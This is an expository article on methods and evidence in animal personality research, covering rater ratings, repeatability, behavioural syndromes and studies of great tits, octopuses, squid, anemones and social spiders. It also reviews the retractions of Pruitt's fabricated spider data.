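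Uher and Visalberghi think the raters were probably applying stereotypes about men and women to monkeys. This is plausible, but if the raters had simply exaggerated sex differences, they should have exaggerated the two real ones too, but they underestimated both. They may instead have seen correctly that males win more fights, then assumed that animals that win fights must also be fearless and competitive. That would be an implicit personality theory about dominant animals rather than a stereotype about males. Comparing dominant females with subordinate males could help distinguish these explanations.

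The behavioural measures may also have missed some real differences. The Rome comparison had 11 males and 16 females, and with groups that small, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about half the time. A test of anxiousness that is unrelated to the ratings may be a poor test. The raters had known their monkeys for nearly four years on average, whereas the researchers recorded each monkey for about 31 hours. For anxiousness, there is stronger evidence that the two methods conflict than there is about which one is wrong.

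A year later, six of the raters also wrote down how they understood the items. Only 54 per cent of the words and phrases they used matched the trait the researchers intended, or 61 per cent if closely related traits count as matches. One item, meant to measure food orientation, described a monkey that arrives quickly when there is food. One rater took it to mean "gluttonous" and another "reactive", while others mentioned dominance. Another item described a monkey that jumps at the grate and may try to grab a person. Some raters took this as a sign of boldness and others as a sign that the monkey felt threatened.

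This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name a trait from such an item, but less of one for the ratings themselves, because the researchers had asked what type of monkey behaves this way. Two keepers can disagree about whether Mona grabs visitors out of fear or boldness and still agree about how often she does it. The raters' explanations matched the researchers' intentions better for adjectives (72 per cent) than for behavioural items (54 per cent), but the two figures come from different tasks, because for adjectives the raters had to describe typical behaviour.

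### Do different instruments find the same dimensions?

Weiss judges the research as a whole more favourably. He concludes that different questionnaires and records of behaviour usually yield all or some of the same dimensions for a given species. On this view, the three dimensions from the old macaque list do not conflict with the six from King and Figueredo's questionnaire, because the shorter list yielded some of the same dimensions as the longer one.

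Capuchins allow a direct comparison. When Uher and Visalberghi applied factor analysis to the ratings of all 150 monkeys, they settled on five dimensions. Robinson and colleagues, who include Weiss, describe these as comparable to the five that the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire had yielded in brown capuchins. Four pairs look alike:

| Hominoid Personality Questionnaire | Items from the capuchins' repertoire |
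|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Dominant, competitive, aggressive |
| Openness | Curious, inventive, persistent |
| Sociability | Gregarious, prosocial |
| Neuroticism | Excitable, vigilant |
| Attentiveness | No single counterpart |

Persistence belongs to Attentiveness in the first questionnaire, but in the second it joined curiosity, and the adjective for distractibility joined a fifth dimension of playful, active and impulsive behaviour. Weiss uses a comparison with random numbers to decide how many dimensions to keep. That method suggested 11, but Uher and Visalberghi kept five because the others were small and overlapped.

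The resemblance is still impressive, since one set of items came largely from human personality research and the other from publications on capuchin behaviour. But both analyses used ratings, so the raters may have applied the same ideas about monkeys to both sets. Weiss can cite similar dimensions in recorded behaviour for several other primates, but the group of capuchins with behavioural measures in Rome was too small for a factor analysis of those measures.

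In these ratings, the food orientation items grouped with those for dominance and competitiveness instead of forming their own dimension, perhaps because dominant monkeys get to the food first. Food orientation can still be a useful narrow trait, just as "talkative" is useful for describing a person even though it falls under extraversion. But deriving items from the species being studied does not necessarily produce new broad dimensions.

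Weiss's argument gives good reason to trust the dimensions that keep reappearing, but much less reason to think they are the only ones, because two questionnaires can omit the same trait. To find out whether food orientation adds anything, researchers could rate a large group of apes on both food orientation and the existing items, then record a later outcome, such as weight gain or fights at feeding time. If food orientation predicted the outcome among apes with similar scores on the existing dimensions, those dimensions would be incomplete.

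### Four dimensions in mice

Oren Forkosh, Stoyo Karamihalev and colleagues (2019) looked for personality dimensions in mice without having people rate the animals. They dyed each mouse's fur a different colour and used video to track groups living together undisturbed (Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry, *Individual differences in mice*, 2019). From the footage they measured 60 behaviours, such as how close a mouse stayed to others, whether it chased them or ran away, and how long it spent eating or in the nest.

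They then reduced the 60 behaviours to four dimensions using linear discriminant analysis (Adolphs and Xu, 2024, *Which animals have personality?*). Factor analysis groups behaviours that vary together, whereas discriminant analysis finds the combination of behaviours that best distinguishes individuals, relative to how much each individual varies from day to day. Here are invented records for three mice on two nights.

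| Mouse | Chases (night 1, night 2) | Minutes spent eating (night 1, night 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 20, 22 | 60, 30 |
| Blue | 10, 12 | 35, 65 |
| Green | 0, 2 | 70, 40 |

The three mice average 21, 11 and 1 chases a night, and these averages have a variance of 100. Each mouse's own count has a variance of only 2 from night to night, so the ratio of the two variances is 50. For eating, the averages of 45, 50 and 55 minutes have a variance of 25, but each mouse's own variance is 450, so the ratio is only about 0.06. We can therefore tell the mice apart by how often they chase, but hardly at all by how long they eat.

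The method gives every behaviour a weight and adds up the weighted behaviours into one score. If **w** is the list of weights, **B** describes how the behaviours vary between mice and **W** describes how they vary within each mouse, it chooses the weights that maximise

(**w**ᵀ**Bw**) / (**w**ᵀ**Ww**).

A combination of behaviours can work better than any single one. For example, if two behaviours increase when a mouse is hungry, subtracting one from the other removes the effect of hunger and may leave a steadier difference between mice. After the best combination, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

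The method selects for stable scores, so finding them in the same recordings would prove little. With 60 weights to adjust, a computer can find a combination that separates a small number of mice by chance. Forkosh and colleagues therefore checked the four dimensions on separate data. They also mixed up the groups, which is stressful for mice, and found that some behaviours changed while the mice's scores on the four dimensions stayed stable. The scores were related to differences in gene expression in the brain and could distinguish mice with different genetic makeup. Keepers' stereotypes can't explain these results, because no keeper rated the mice.

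People still chose the 60 behaviours and decided what pattern of movement counts as a chase. The problem of missing items also remains, because video tracking can't record the scents and ultrasonic calls that mice use to communicate. If mice differ mainly in how they respond to scent, the analysis could find that difference only through its effects on their movements.

The method also can't distinguish personality traits from other lasting differences. Adolphs and Xu argue that a limp or a difference in running speed does not need a psychological explanation. But a limp that lasts all week would separate one mouse from the others very well, so the analysis could give it a large weight. Researchers have to examine the behaviours behind each score to rule this out.

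Forkosh and colleagues called their dimensions "identity domains" and numbered them. Mice that score high on the first, ID1, chase others more and run away less. "Dominance" would be an obvious name, but it would raise the same questions about human words, because a mouse might chase others for several reasons. The label "ID1" avoids this problem, but researchers cannot infer from it what a high-scoring mouse would do in a situation the cameras have not recorded. It also makes comparison with other species difficult. Chimpanzees do not live in the same enclosure or show the same 60 behaviours, so a researcher would have to decide on other grounds whether a chimpanzee dimension corresponds to ID1.

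Adolphs and Xu prefer to combine the two approaches. They generally recommend that researchers applying human theories to animals start from a widely accepted model, such as the Big Five, and see whether some dimensions drop out. This procedure alone can't add dimensions that people lack, so they would also use analyses like the one in mice to revise the starting model. They suggest trying the same analysis on people's smartphone records, which researchers have generally just matched to the Big Five.

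## Repeated measurement: lasting differences and linked behaviours

Forkosh and colleagues looked for personality in mice by comparing how much the mice differed from one another with how much each mouse varied from night to night. Behavioural ecologists, who count any repeatable difference between individuals as personality, use the same two quantities. Their usual measure is repeatability, the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals.

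### Variance between and within individuals

Suppose a researcher lowers a new object into each stickleback's tank on several days and counts how often the fish approaches it. Each count is the average for all the fish, plus a fixed amount by which this fish lies above or below that average, plus a remainder that changes from day to day with hunger, chance and counting errors. If the fixed amounts and the remainders are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. With V_B for the variance between fish and V_W for the variance within each fish, repeatability is

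R = V_B / (V_B + V_W).

If V_B is 3 and V_W is 5, R is 3/8, or 0.375.

This is also the correlation we should expect between the counts from any two days. Two counts of the same fish share only that fish's fixed amount, so their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) is 3. Each day's counts have a variance of 8, and 3 divided by 8 is again 0.375. Repeatability is therefore the intraclass correlation that ape researchers use for raters, with days in place of raters. Calculating it requires only repeated scores from several subjects, whether fish or language models.

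A repeatability of 0.375 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one fish. If the scores follow a bell curve, the bolder of two fish on Monday will also be bolder on Thursday about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Comparing four-day averages instead of single days raises this to about 75 per cent.

Repeatability can be low even when individuals behave consistently, if they differ little from one another. If V_B were 0.1 and V_W were 0.5, each fish would be much steadier than before, but repeatability would fall to 0.17 because the fish would be much more alike. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, describe repeatability as a measure of relative rather than absolute consistency.

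Repeatability can also change while the differences between individuals stay the same. In *Limited Evidence That Developmental Diet and Density Affect Adult Female Earwig Behaviour*, the repeatability of distance travelled ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 depending on how the earwigs grew up. The analysis assumed that individuals differed by the same amount in every treatment, so the range came entirely from variation that individual differences did not explain.

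Researchers also have to decide which variation to include in the total variance. Suppose changes in water temperature add 2 to the variance of the stickleback counts. Repeatability is 0.30 if the total includes that variance and 0.375 if it doesn't. Nakagawa and colleagues call the second figure adjusted repeatability. They consider it suitable for removing artefacts, such as differences between observers, but not real influences on behaviour, such as temperature. Many published figures are adjusted only because standard software leaves this variance out, so Nakagawa and colleagues recommend that researchers report every variance as well as the repeatability.

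### Three meta-analyses of stability

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, combined 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species. The average was 0.37, meaning that lasting differences between individuals accounted, on average, for about 37% of the variation in a behaviour. Mating behaviour, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable, and activity, mate preference and migration the least. A year later, Hani Freeman and Samuel Gosling reported an average of 0.58 over eight studies in a review of primate personality research. Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, found an average of 0.43 over 31 studies.

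| Review | Animals | Studies | Average | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 98 species, excluding domesticated and zoo animals | 114 | 0.37 | Repeatability |
| Freeman and Gosling | Primates | 8 | 0.58 | Test-retest reliability |
| Fratkin and colleagues | Dogs | 31 | 0.43 | Correlation between two tests |

These results do not show that primates have steadier personalities than dogs, or dogs than wild animals. Bell and colleagues accepted only intraclass correlations and excluded the ordinary correlations that Fratkin and colleagues used. A general rise in scores between two tests does not affect an ordinary correlation, but it lowers unadjusted repeatability because it counts as variation within each dog.

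The reviews also weighted their studies differently. Bell and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which gives the largest studies most of the influence. Fratkin and colleagues preferred a random-effects model, which allows the true consistency to differ between studies and weights them more evenly. With fixed effects, their average for dogs fell from 0.43 to 0.29, below the figure for wild species.

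The behaviours measured also differed. In the first review, 475 of the 759 estimates were of courtship and mate preference, whereas most of the dog studies used ratings on both occasions. Much primate research also relies on ratings, which can summarise months of behaviour, and a keeper may remember the score he gave last time. Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa are also concerned that vertebrates are over-represented in research on animal behaviour, which may make averages of this kind a poor guide to animals in general.

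Consistency also depends on the test and the interval between tests. The average correlation was 0.49 when dogs took exactly the same test twice and 0.27 when the two tests differed. For adult dogs, it was 0.60 when the tests were less than ten weeks apart and 0.32 when they were more than 24 weeks apart. *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of tests with new objects, also found higher repeatability in short-term studies. Bell and colleagues found the same for intervals of less than a year, but only after removing two unusually large studies. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how long a difference lasts.

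### Behavioural syndromes

Huntingford found that the sticklebacks most aggressive towards rivals also tended to be boldest towards a predator, the pike. Ecologists call this a behavioural syndrome, a correlation across individuals between different behaviours or between behaviour in different situations.

In 2004 Andrew Sih, Alison Bell and colleagues developed a general framework for such links. They argued that an animal cannot always adjust each behaviour separately, so a tendency that helps it in one situation may harm it in another. For example, an aggressive stickleback may win a good territory but also swim too close to a pike. A biologist who studied only its encounters with pike would wonder why natural selection had not made it more careful, but on this view its gains against rivals may outweigh the risk.

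The argument requires that the same individuals are both aggressive and bold. A correlation between two behaviours measured once each does not establish this. Suppose boldness and aggression each have a between-fish variance (V_B) of 3 and a within-fish variance (V_W) of 5. Aggressive fish are no bolder than others over the long run, but hunger makes any fish both bolder and more aggressive for a day. If the covariance within fish is 4, a researcher who tested each fish on only one day would find a raw correlation of 4/8, or 0.5, and wrongly report a syndrome.

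The raw correlation can also be zero when lasting differences in two behaviours are linked. Suppose aggressive fish tend to be bolder, with a covariance between fish of 2.4 and so a correlation of 2.4/3, or 0.8. Suppose also that a fish that spends a day attacking its neighbours has less time to approach new objects, which produces a covariance within fish of −2.4. The two covariances cancel, so the raw correlation is zero.

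In general, if r_B is the correlation between individuals, r_W the correlation within them, and R₁ and R₂ the repeatabilities of the two behaviours, then

raw correlation = r_B √(R₁R₂) + r_W √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)).

If both behaviours have the average repeatability of 0.37, r_B has a weight of 0.37 and r_W a weight of 0.63 in the raw correlation, which therefore depends more on day-to-day changes than on lasting differences.

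To separate the two, researchers have to measure both behaviours several times in each animal. A simple method is to correlate boldness on Monday with aggression on Thursday. If Monday's hunger has passed by Thursday, the two scores can be related only through lasting differences between the fish. This correlation would be zero in the first example and 2.4/8, or 0.3, in the second. Dividing 0.3 by the repeatability of 0.375 gives the true correlation of 0.8. Researchers usually fit a statistical model that estimates r_B and r_W together from all the records.

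Detecting lasting differences and linked behaviours takes a lot of data. *Personality and metabolic scope in wild mice* reports 902 measurements of docility in 148 mice, with a repeatability of only 0.27, and notes that low repeatability makes correlations between individuals harder to detect. Fratkin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which different behaviours measured at the same time correlated at only 0.20 on average, and some of that correlation may come from temporary states such as hunger.

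Long records can reveal a syndrome even when one of the behaviours is not very repeatable. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports on 118 estuarine crocodiles tracked over ten years. Repeatability was 0.37 for daily activity but only 0.13 for sociability, measured as the proportion of other crocodiles an animal associated with. A single afternoon of testing cannot compensate for such a noisy measure, but several thousand days of tracking can.

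Other links between behaviours do not last. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* (2015) found that activity and aggression were repeatable across life stages but boldness was not, and found no consistent syndrome as the birds matured. In *Personality in Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, Paukner, Wooddell and Jolivald (2026) studied 26 captive capuchins. The observed behaviours formed sensible clusters related to stress, activity and social engagement, but both these clusters and those from tests with new things had low stability over time. A researcher who recorded the monkeys during only one period could easily have mistaken the clusters for personality dimensions.

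### Reaction norms

Repeatability treats an animal's lasting difference as a fixed amount above or below average. That leaves out differences like those among the Leipzig apes, which varied in whom they threatened. Ecologists describe such differences with a reaction norm, an individual's pattern of response across situations. The simplest reaction norm is a straight line whose height is the animal's average behaviour and whose slope is how much that behaviour changes from one situation to another.

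Here are invented counts of how many times two birds hop around an unfamiliar room. Each bird visits the room twice in silence and twice while a recording of a hawk plays.

| Bird | Silence | Hawk calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20, 22 | 8, 10 | 15 |
| Blue | 12, 14 | 12, 14 | 13 |

Both birds are consistent, since neither bird's count changes by more than two when the situation is the same. But Red is the more active bird in silence, and Blue is the more active bird during the hawk calls. Someone who ignored the recording and calculated repeatability from all eight counts would get an estimate below zero, which means no evidence of lasting differences. Two birds are far too few for a real estimate, but the same thing happens in large groups if many of the lines cross.

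Bell and colleagues explain that flexible behaviour does not necessarily reduce repeatability. If hawk calls made every bird hop ten fewer times, the birds' ranking by number of hops would stay the same. The ranking can change only if the birds respond differently to the calls.

Great tits provide a real example of crossing lines. *Adaptive individual variation in phenological responses to perceived predation levels* reports that fast-exploring birds bred relatively late when there seemed to be few predators and relatively early when there seemed to be many. Whether fast explorers breed earlier than slow ones therefore depends on how many predators there seem to be.

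### Great tits in good and poor winters

Studies of the great tit, a common European songbird, also provide some of the best evidence that a short behaviour test can be related to survival. At Westerheide in the Netherlands, researchers caught wild great tits, kept them overnight and released them one at a time into a room with five artificial trees. They counted the flights and hops each bird made in the first two minutes, then returned it to the wood. Birds with high counts are known as fast explorers.

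The researchers then recorded which adults survived from one breeding season to the next between 1999 and 2002. Beech trees produced plenty of seeds only in the second of the three winters.

| Winter | Males that tended to survive better | Females that tended to survive better |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (1999–2000 and 2001–2002) | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |
| Good (2000–2001) | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |

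The researchers suggested that food and territory matter differently to the two sexes. Males dominate females, so females suffer more from competition for scarce winter food, and an aggressive, fast-exploring female may get more of it. After a good winter, more birds survive to compete for territories, which may favour aggressive males. This explanation is plausible, but the study included only one good winter, so anything else unusual about that year could explain the reversal.

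Later work tested whether crowding was the cause. *Density fluctuations represent a key process maintaining personality variation* (Nicolaus, Tinbergen and colleagues, 2016) compared survival over four years in 12 woodland plots. Fast explorers survived better at low density and slow explorers at high density. According to the Max Planck Society's *Competition favours shy tits*, the birds explored faster when density rose from one year to the next, although slower exploration would have improved their chances of survival. If individuals cannot change enough to suit each year, changing conditions can keep both kinds of bird in the population.

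A much larger analysis supports the idea that selection on exploration changes, but not that breeding density is the general cause. In *Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations*, Mouchet, Cole and colleagues (2021) combined data on more than 3,500 great tits from five populations, each followed for 4 to 18 years. On average, exploration made no difference to a measure combining survival with the number of offspring that went on to breed locally, but it raised that measure in some places and years and lowered it in others. Differences between the five populations accounted for 47 per cent of this variation, and year-to-year changes shared by all five accounted for 19 per cent. Allowing for breeding density did not noticeably reduce the variation.

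Mouchet and colleagues suggest that beech seeds may explain the shared differences between years, because beeches often produce large crops in the same year across the continent. They did not test this directly, so the pattern from the first three winters remains a reasonable hypothesis. The larger analysis better supports the idea that the exploration score is related to something that matters outside the test room, which the overall average alone would not have shown.

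### Stable surroundings and unnamed traits

Animals may behave consistently because their surroundings stay the same. Suppose half the sticklebacks live in tanks beside a noisy pump, and the noise makes them approach new objects less often. The noise affects the same fish every day, so the formula counts its effect as variance between individuals. If the noise accounts for 2 of the 3 units of V_B, the fish themselves contribute only 1 of the 8 units of total variance, and most of the repeatability of 0.375 comes from the noise.

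Bell and colleagues expected behaviour to be less repeatable in the field than in the laboratory because conditions outdoors change more, but their review found that it was more repeatable. One possible reason is that wild animals often keep to their own territories, so each animal's surroundings stay different from its neighbours', which could make their behaviour consistently different too.

Moving animals can help separate their lasting differences from the effects of their surroundings, and the mouse scores of Forkosh and colleagues stayed stable in new groups. Testing every great tit in the same room also removes differences in surroundings during the test, but a bird could still be affected by a poor territory. The researchers at Westerheide checked for this by comparing birds that had occupied the same nest box in different years. Repeatability for nest boxes was −0.09 for males and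 −0.08 for females, giving no sign that particular boxes produced or attracted particular kinds of explorer.

Genetic studies provide another check. In four of the populations that Mouchet and colleagues studied, the repeatability of exploration was between 0.34 and 0.44, and its heritability was between 0.10 and 0.30. Dividing heritability by repeatability suggests that genes account for about three quarters of the lasting differences in Wytham Woods in England but only about a quarter at Lauwersmeer in the Netherlands. *The behaviour–performance continuum* cites an average of 52 per cent across animal studies. The remaining differences can still reflect personality, as when a hard first winter leaves a bird cautious for life. The objection applies only to differences that would disappear if the animals exchanged homes.

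The most recent meta-analysis, *Global meta‐analysis reveals urban‐associated behavioural differences among wild populations* (Burkhard, Dochtermann and Charmantier, 2026), combined 81 studies and found that urban animals were on average bolder, more aggressive, more exploratory and more active than non-urban animals of the same species. A researcher who pooled the two groups would therefore find larger differences between individuals than exist in either group. The meta-analysis found no strong evidence that urban life changes repeatability or the correlations between behaviours, but the question is still open because it had only 13 comparisons for repeatability and 14 for correlations, and most of the studies were of birds.

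Critics also object that repeatability does not identify the trait. A great tit that hops around an unfamiliar room may be curious, restless or looking for a way out, and the number of hops would be equally repeatable in each case. Repeatability also does not distinguish behaviour from physiology. In the study of wild mice, metabolic scope, a measure of how far an animal can raise its energy use, had a repeatability of 0.31, slightly higher than the figure for docility. This is one reason repeatable behaviour in a spider may not convince a psychologist that spiders have personality.

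Ecologists can reply that they often do not need to know whether a bird is curious to study how exploration affects its survival, because natural selection acts on what the bird does. This is a good answer for questions about evolution, but it is less satisfactory when researchers go on to call the bird "bold" and expect it to be bold in other situations. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* describes this kind of mismatch between the statistical definition of personality, which requires only differences between individuals, and conceptual definitions, which also concern how limited an individual's flexibility is.

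Researchers can check how well a score applies in other settings by recording the same animals there. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports that wild crickets differed repeatably in shyness, activity and exploration in laboratory tests. For shyness, the variance was 0.30 between crickets and 0.90 within them, giving a repeatability of 0.25. The laboratory results predicted only some of the crickets' behaviour in the wild.

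## Octopuses, fish, spiders and insects: how far the idea of personality reaches

Researchers can calculate repeatability for any animal that repeats a behaviour, so they have been able to look for personality in species that keepers would not think to rate. Most have still studied vertebrates. *High In Situ Repeatability of Behaviour Indicates Animal Personality* (Briffa and Greenaway, 2011) reports that, of the 759 repeatability estimates Bell and colleagues combined, 493 came from vertebrates, 246 from insects, 16 from arachnids, four from crustaceans and none from any other group. Yet invertebrates make up more than 95 per cent of animal species. According to *Description of a personality syndrome in a common and invasive ground beetle*, people used to assume that invertebrates behave in fixed ways and so differ little from one another.

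### Forty-four red octopuses

Workers at the Seattle Aquarium gave names to only three kinds of animal: seals, sea otters and giant Pacific octopuses. One octopus, Emily Dickinson, hid behind the backdrop of her tank so persistently that the aquarium replaced her with a more active animal. Another, Lucretia McEvil, ripped up the inside of her tank and frightened her keepers. In *Eight Arms, With Attitude*, Mather (2007) recalls that these octopuses led her and Roland Anderson, a biologist at the aquarium, to ask whether octopuses have something like human personality.

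For *Personalities of Octopuses (Octopus-rubescens)*, Mather and Anderson (1993) tested 44 red octopuses in three everyday situations. In the alerting test, the experimenter opened the tank lid and leaned in until the octopus could see their head. In the threat test, the experimenter touched the octopus with a test-tube brush, and in the feeding test, they dropped a live crab into the tank. Each octopus took each test seven times within two weeks. The brush produced the most varied reactions. Some octopuses grabbed it and puffed themselves up, while others shot to the far end of the tank in a cloud of ink.

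The researchers distinguished 19 behaviours. One was how an octopus caught the crab, which, according to The Independent's *Ivory Towers*, they scored 2 for a jet-assisted leap, 1 for walking over to it and 0 for waiting for it to arrive. Factor analysis then gave three uncorrelated dimensions, which they called Activity, Reactivity and Avoidance. Highly avoidant octopuses tended to stay in their dens. Some of them shrank at the first sight of the brush, and others practically ignored it.

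The three dimensions accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in the 19 behaviours. Factor analysis finds patterns even in random data, and with random scores for 44 animals on 19 behaviours, the three largest components would typically account for about a third of the variance. If Mather and Anderson analysed one score per octopus for each behaviour, their three dimensions explained only modestly more variance than would be expected by chance.

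The names of the dimensions are also open to question. The Independent gives them as activity, emotionality and sociability, the three temperaments the psychologists Arnold Buss and Robert Plomin described in people. Mather had not expected to find sociability, because octopuses live alone. An octopus that keeps away from the experimenter may resemble an unsociable person, but calling the behaviour "avoidance" assumes less about the animal.

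It is unclear whether the differences between individual octopuses lasted even two weeks. Mather writes that individuals gave the same responses after several exposures, and in *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before* she writes that their positions on the dimensions were stable. Other octopus researchers have cited the 1993 study as showing that the dimensions were not consistent over the two weeks. Neither side gives a repeatability figure. Mather says that octopuses have personality, with the reservation that the differences might be genetically preprogrammed. The doubt about stability is more serious, because genetic preprogramming would not disqualify the differences as personality traits in a chimpanzee or a great tit.

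### Consistent for a day

Pronk and two colleagues, who dispute the stability of the 1993 dimensions, ran their own study, *Video playback demonstrates episodic personality in the gloomy octopus* (2010). They caught 31 wild octopuses in Sydney Harbour and tested each on three days spaced four days apart. A monitor against the end of the tank showed videos of a crab, an unfamiliar jar, another octopus and, as a control, an empty aquarium. The researchers used recordings to score how soon each octopus approached, how far it moved, how often it touched the screen end of the tank and how its skin changed. The scorer did not know which octopus or test day each recording showed.

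On any one day, an octopus that attacked the crab quickly also tended to approach the jar and the other octopus quickly. All 18 same-day correlations between situations were significant, ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. Between days, none of the 18 correlations was significant, and repeatability was at most 0.07. One octopus rushed at the video of its rival and touched it repeatedly on the first day, then hid motionless behind a pot on the second. Pronk and colleagues called this pattern "episodic personality". A researcher who tested the octopuses only once would have reported a behavioural syndrome, as with the imaginary hungry sticklebacks.

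However, the calculations may have produced some of this pattern. To allow for daily changes in hunger and the like, the researchers subtracted each octopus's score during the control video from its other three scores that day. Suppose all four scores were unrelated random numbers with a variance of 1. Each corrected score would have a variance of 2, and any two from the same day would have a covariance of 1, because both contain the same subtracted number. They would therefore correlate at 0.5. Pronk and colleagues' 18 correlations average 0.55.

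Subtracting the control-video scores could also have hidden lasting differences between octopuses. An octopus that is always restless will be restless during the control video too, so the subtraction removes much of what distinguishes it from calmer ones. Correlating the uncorrected scores between days would show whether this happened.

### Do early differences last?

David Sinn gave similar tests to 37 California two-spot octopuses during the first nine weeks of their lives, which last about a year. He derived four dimensions from fifteen behaviours. Octopuses from the same brood developed in similar ways, although each lived alone in a small, bare chamber. Mather calls the genetic effects clear, but brood-mates also share a mother, and the quality of her eggs could make them alike. All the broods changed with age, and Sinn did not raise them to maturity, so the study can't show whether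 a bold hatchling becomes a bold adult.

The dumpling squid is easier to follow because it lives only five to eight months. Sinn, Gosling and Moltschaniwskyj (2008), in *Development of shy/bold behaviour in squid*, gave squid a threat test and a feeding test at five ages across the whole life span. Within each test, individual differences in boldness were consistent before sexual maturity and again after it, but during maturation some squid changed more than others. Shy animals changed more in the feeding test, and bold animals changed more in the threat test. A young squid's score therefore predicts its behaviour over the next few weeks better than its behaviour as an adult.

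Boldness in one test did not correlate with boldness in the other at any age. A squid that stands its ground against a threat may be timid about food, so "a bold squid" is a misleading description unless it includes the situation. To estimate how heritable these behaviours are, Sinn, Apiolaza and Moltschaniwskyj (2006), in *Heritability and fitness-related consequences of squid personality traits*, mated single males with several females and compared the offspring. This is a stronger design than comparing broods, because any resemblance between half-siblings that share only a father can't come from a shared mother's eggs. Behaviour in the threat test had heritabilities of 0.2 to 0.8, whereas Mather reports that behaviour in the feeding test was not heritable.

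### Fish, insects and shrimps

Many studies of fish measure boldness as the time a fish takes to leave a shelter. Briffa and Greenaway cite research on the bishop, a small freshwater fish, in which larger fish took longer to come out, possibly because metabolism depends on size and a large fish can wait longer for its next meal. A researcher who measured only this behaviour could easily mistake a big fish for a cautious one. Comparing fish of the same size or adding a second measure of caution would help. Even then, the result might not hold for life, since sticklebacks that are bold and aggressive at one age can behave quite differently later.

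Among insects, the study of wild crickets is a better case, because it measured three behaviours (shyness, activity and exploration) and not just one.

Measuring several behaviours can also show that a familiar trait name does not fit. *Among‐individual behavioural variation in the ornamental red cherry shrimp, Neocaridina heteropoda* describes tests, adapted from research on fish, in which a shrimp explored an open space or chose when to leave shelter for food. Seven of the eight behaviours were repeatable, and a single dimension accounted for 61 per cent of the variation between individuals. The researchers had expected this dimension to run from shy to bold, but several behaviours that should then have risen together went in opposite directions. Someone who had recorded only one of the eight would probably have called it boldness and could not have discovered that the name did not fit.

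### Sea anemones in their rock pools

Sea anemones have a diffuse net of nerves and no brain. When something disturbs a beadlet anemone, it pulls in its tentacles and closes, and it can't feed or fight until it reopens. Briffa and Greenaway squirted seawater from a syringe at anemones on two shores in south-west England and timed how long each took to reopen. They did this three times over about two weeks with 65 animals.

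Repeatability was 0.84, more than twice the average of 0.37 that Bell and colleagues found. Lasting differences between anemones had a standard deviation of about 174 seconds, compared with about 77 seconds for a single anemone's variation from one occasion to another. Larger anemones took slightly longer to reopen, but the correlation was only 0.27.

This is strong evidence of a lasting difference in one behaviour, but not that the difference came from the anemones themselves. Each animal stayed in its own spot in its own pool, and the researchers could include only those they found there again. Waves may make an anemone in an exposed pool close for longer every time. The researchers measured water temperature on one shore, and repeatability was 0.90 after they adjusted for it, but they did not measure waves, food or predators. Retesting the anemones in identical tanks would separate the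 effect of the animal from that of its pool.

### What remains of the research on social spiders

A few spider species live in colonies, which makes them useful for studying how individual personalities affect a group. The behavioural ecologist Jonathan Pruitt became a leading figure in this field, partly by supplying other scientists with data. In 2014 Pruitt and Kate Laskowski reported that spiders living with the same companions developed more distinct personalities. After a colleague alerted Laskowski to duplicated numbers in the data for one of her papers with Pruitt, she found that only 27 per cent of the observations seemed to be unique, according to Futurism's *Web of Lies*.

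Duplicated data make a study look more precise than it is. If someone enters each spider's record four times under different names, 25 spiders look like 100 and the standard errors are half what they should be. A chance difference can then appear highly significant.

By the end of January 2020, researchers were checking dozens of papers, and Pruitt was denying suspicions of fraud (Pennisi, 2020, *Spider biologist denies suspicions of widespread data fraud*). By August, journals had retracted six, and Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher uses legal threats, public records requests to prevent retractions* (2020) described Pruitt's efforts to stop more. Pruitt resigned from McMaster University in Canada in 2022. The number of retractions had reached at least 15 by May 2023, according to an update to Popular Science's *Brilliant 10* (2015), a list of promising scientists that had included Pruitt.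 In a later apology quoted by SWNS, Pruitt regretted "data irregularities and time-keeping oversights" but did not say they were deliberate.

A McMaster University committee went further and concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that Pruitt had engaged in fabrication and falsification in eight papers. The university published a summary of the committee's findings in *Research Integrity*.

| Papers | What the committee found |
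|---|---|
| Three on whether stable company makes spiders more distinct or helps them perform better (2014–2016) | Duplicated sequences of data, and fabrication about whether spiders were collected and tested |
| Two on how individual personalities shape a colony's behaviour and division of tasks (2013) | Boldness scores repeated across the two papers more than chance or biology could explain |
| One in Nature on selection between groups (2014) | Additional experiments that never took place |
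| Two on aggressiveness and on influential "keystone" individuals (2014 and 2016) | Identical values in papers about two different species |

The more basic claim, that individual spiders behave consistently, does not depend on these papers. The 16 arachnid estimates in the review by Bell and colleagues appeared at least four years before the earliest of them. But 16 is a small number, and the estimates do not cover colonies. The claims that familiar companions make personalities more distinct, or that a few bold individuals direct a colony, need new experiments by other researchers. Findings against personality need checking too. In *Notes on two recent publications*, Purcell (2020) announced that she and a co-author were rechecking data from a paper written with Pruitt. That paper had concluded that social context, but not individual personality, affected how immigrant spiders fared.

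The usual tests of reliability might not have caught the problem, because they all rest on the assumption that somebody made the observations. Laskowski could not answer a question about methods at a conference because, as she told The Walrus, "Jonathan collected all the data". The octopus researchers in Sydney kept video recordings, which at least allow a second person to score the same animals again.

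### What should count as personality?

Briffa and Greenaway use the ecologists' definition of personality, which requires only one repeatable behaviour. If further tests confirm that some anemones always reopen later than others, that difference would count as personality under this definition. Briffa and Greenaway also mention highly repeatable behaviour in single-celled organisms. Taken literally, the definition would extend personality to bacteria and to any language model whose answers differ reliably from another's.

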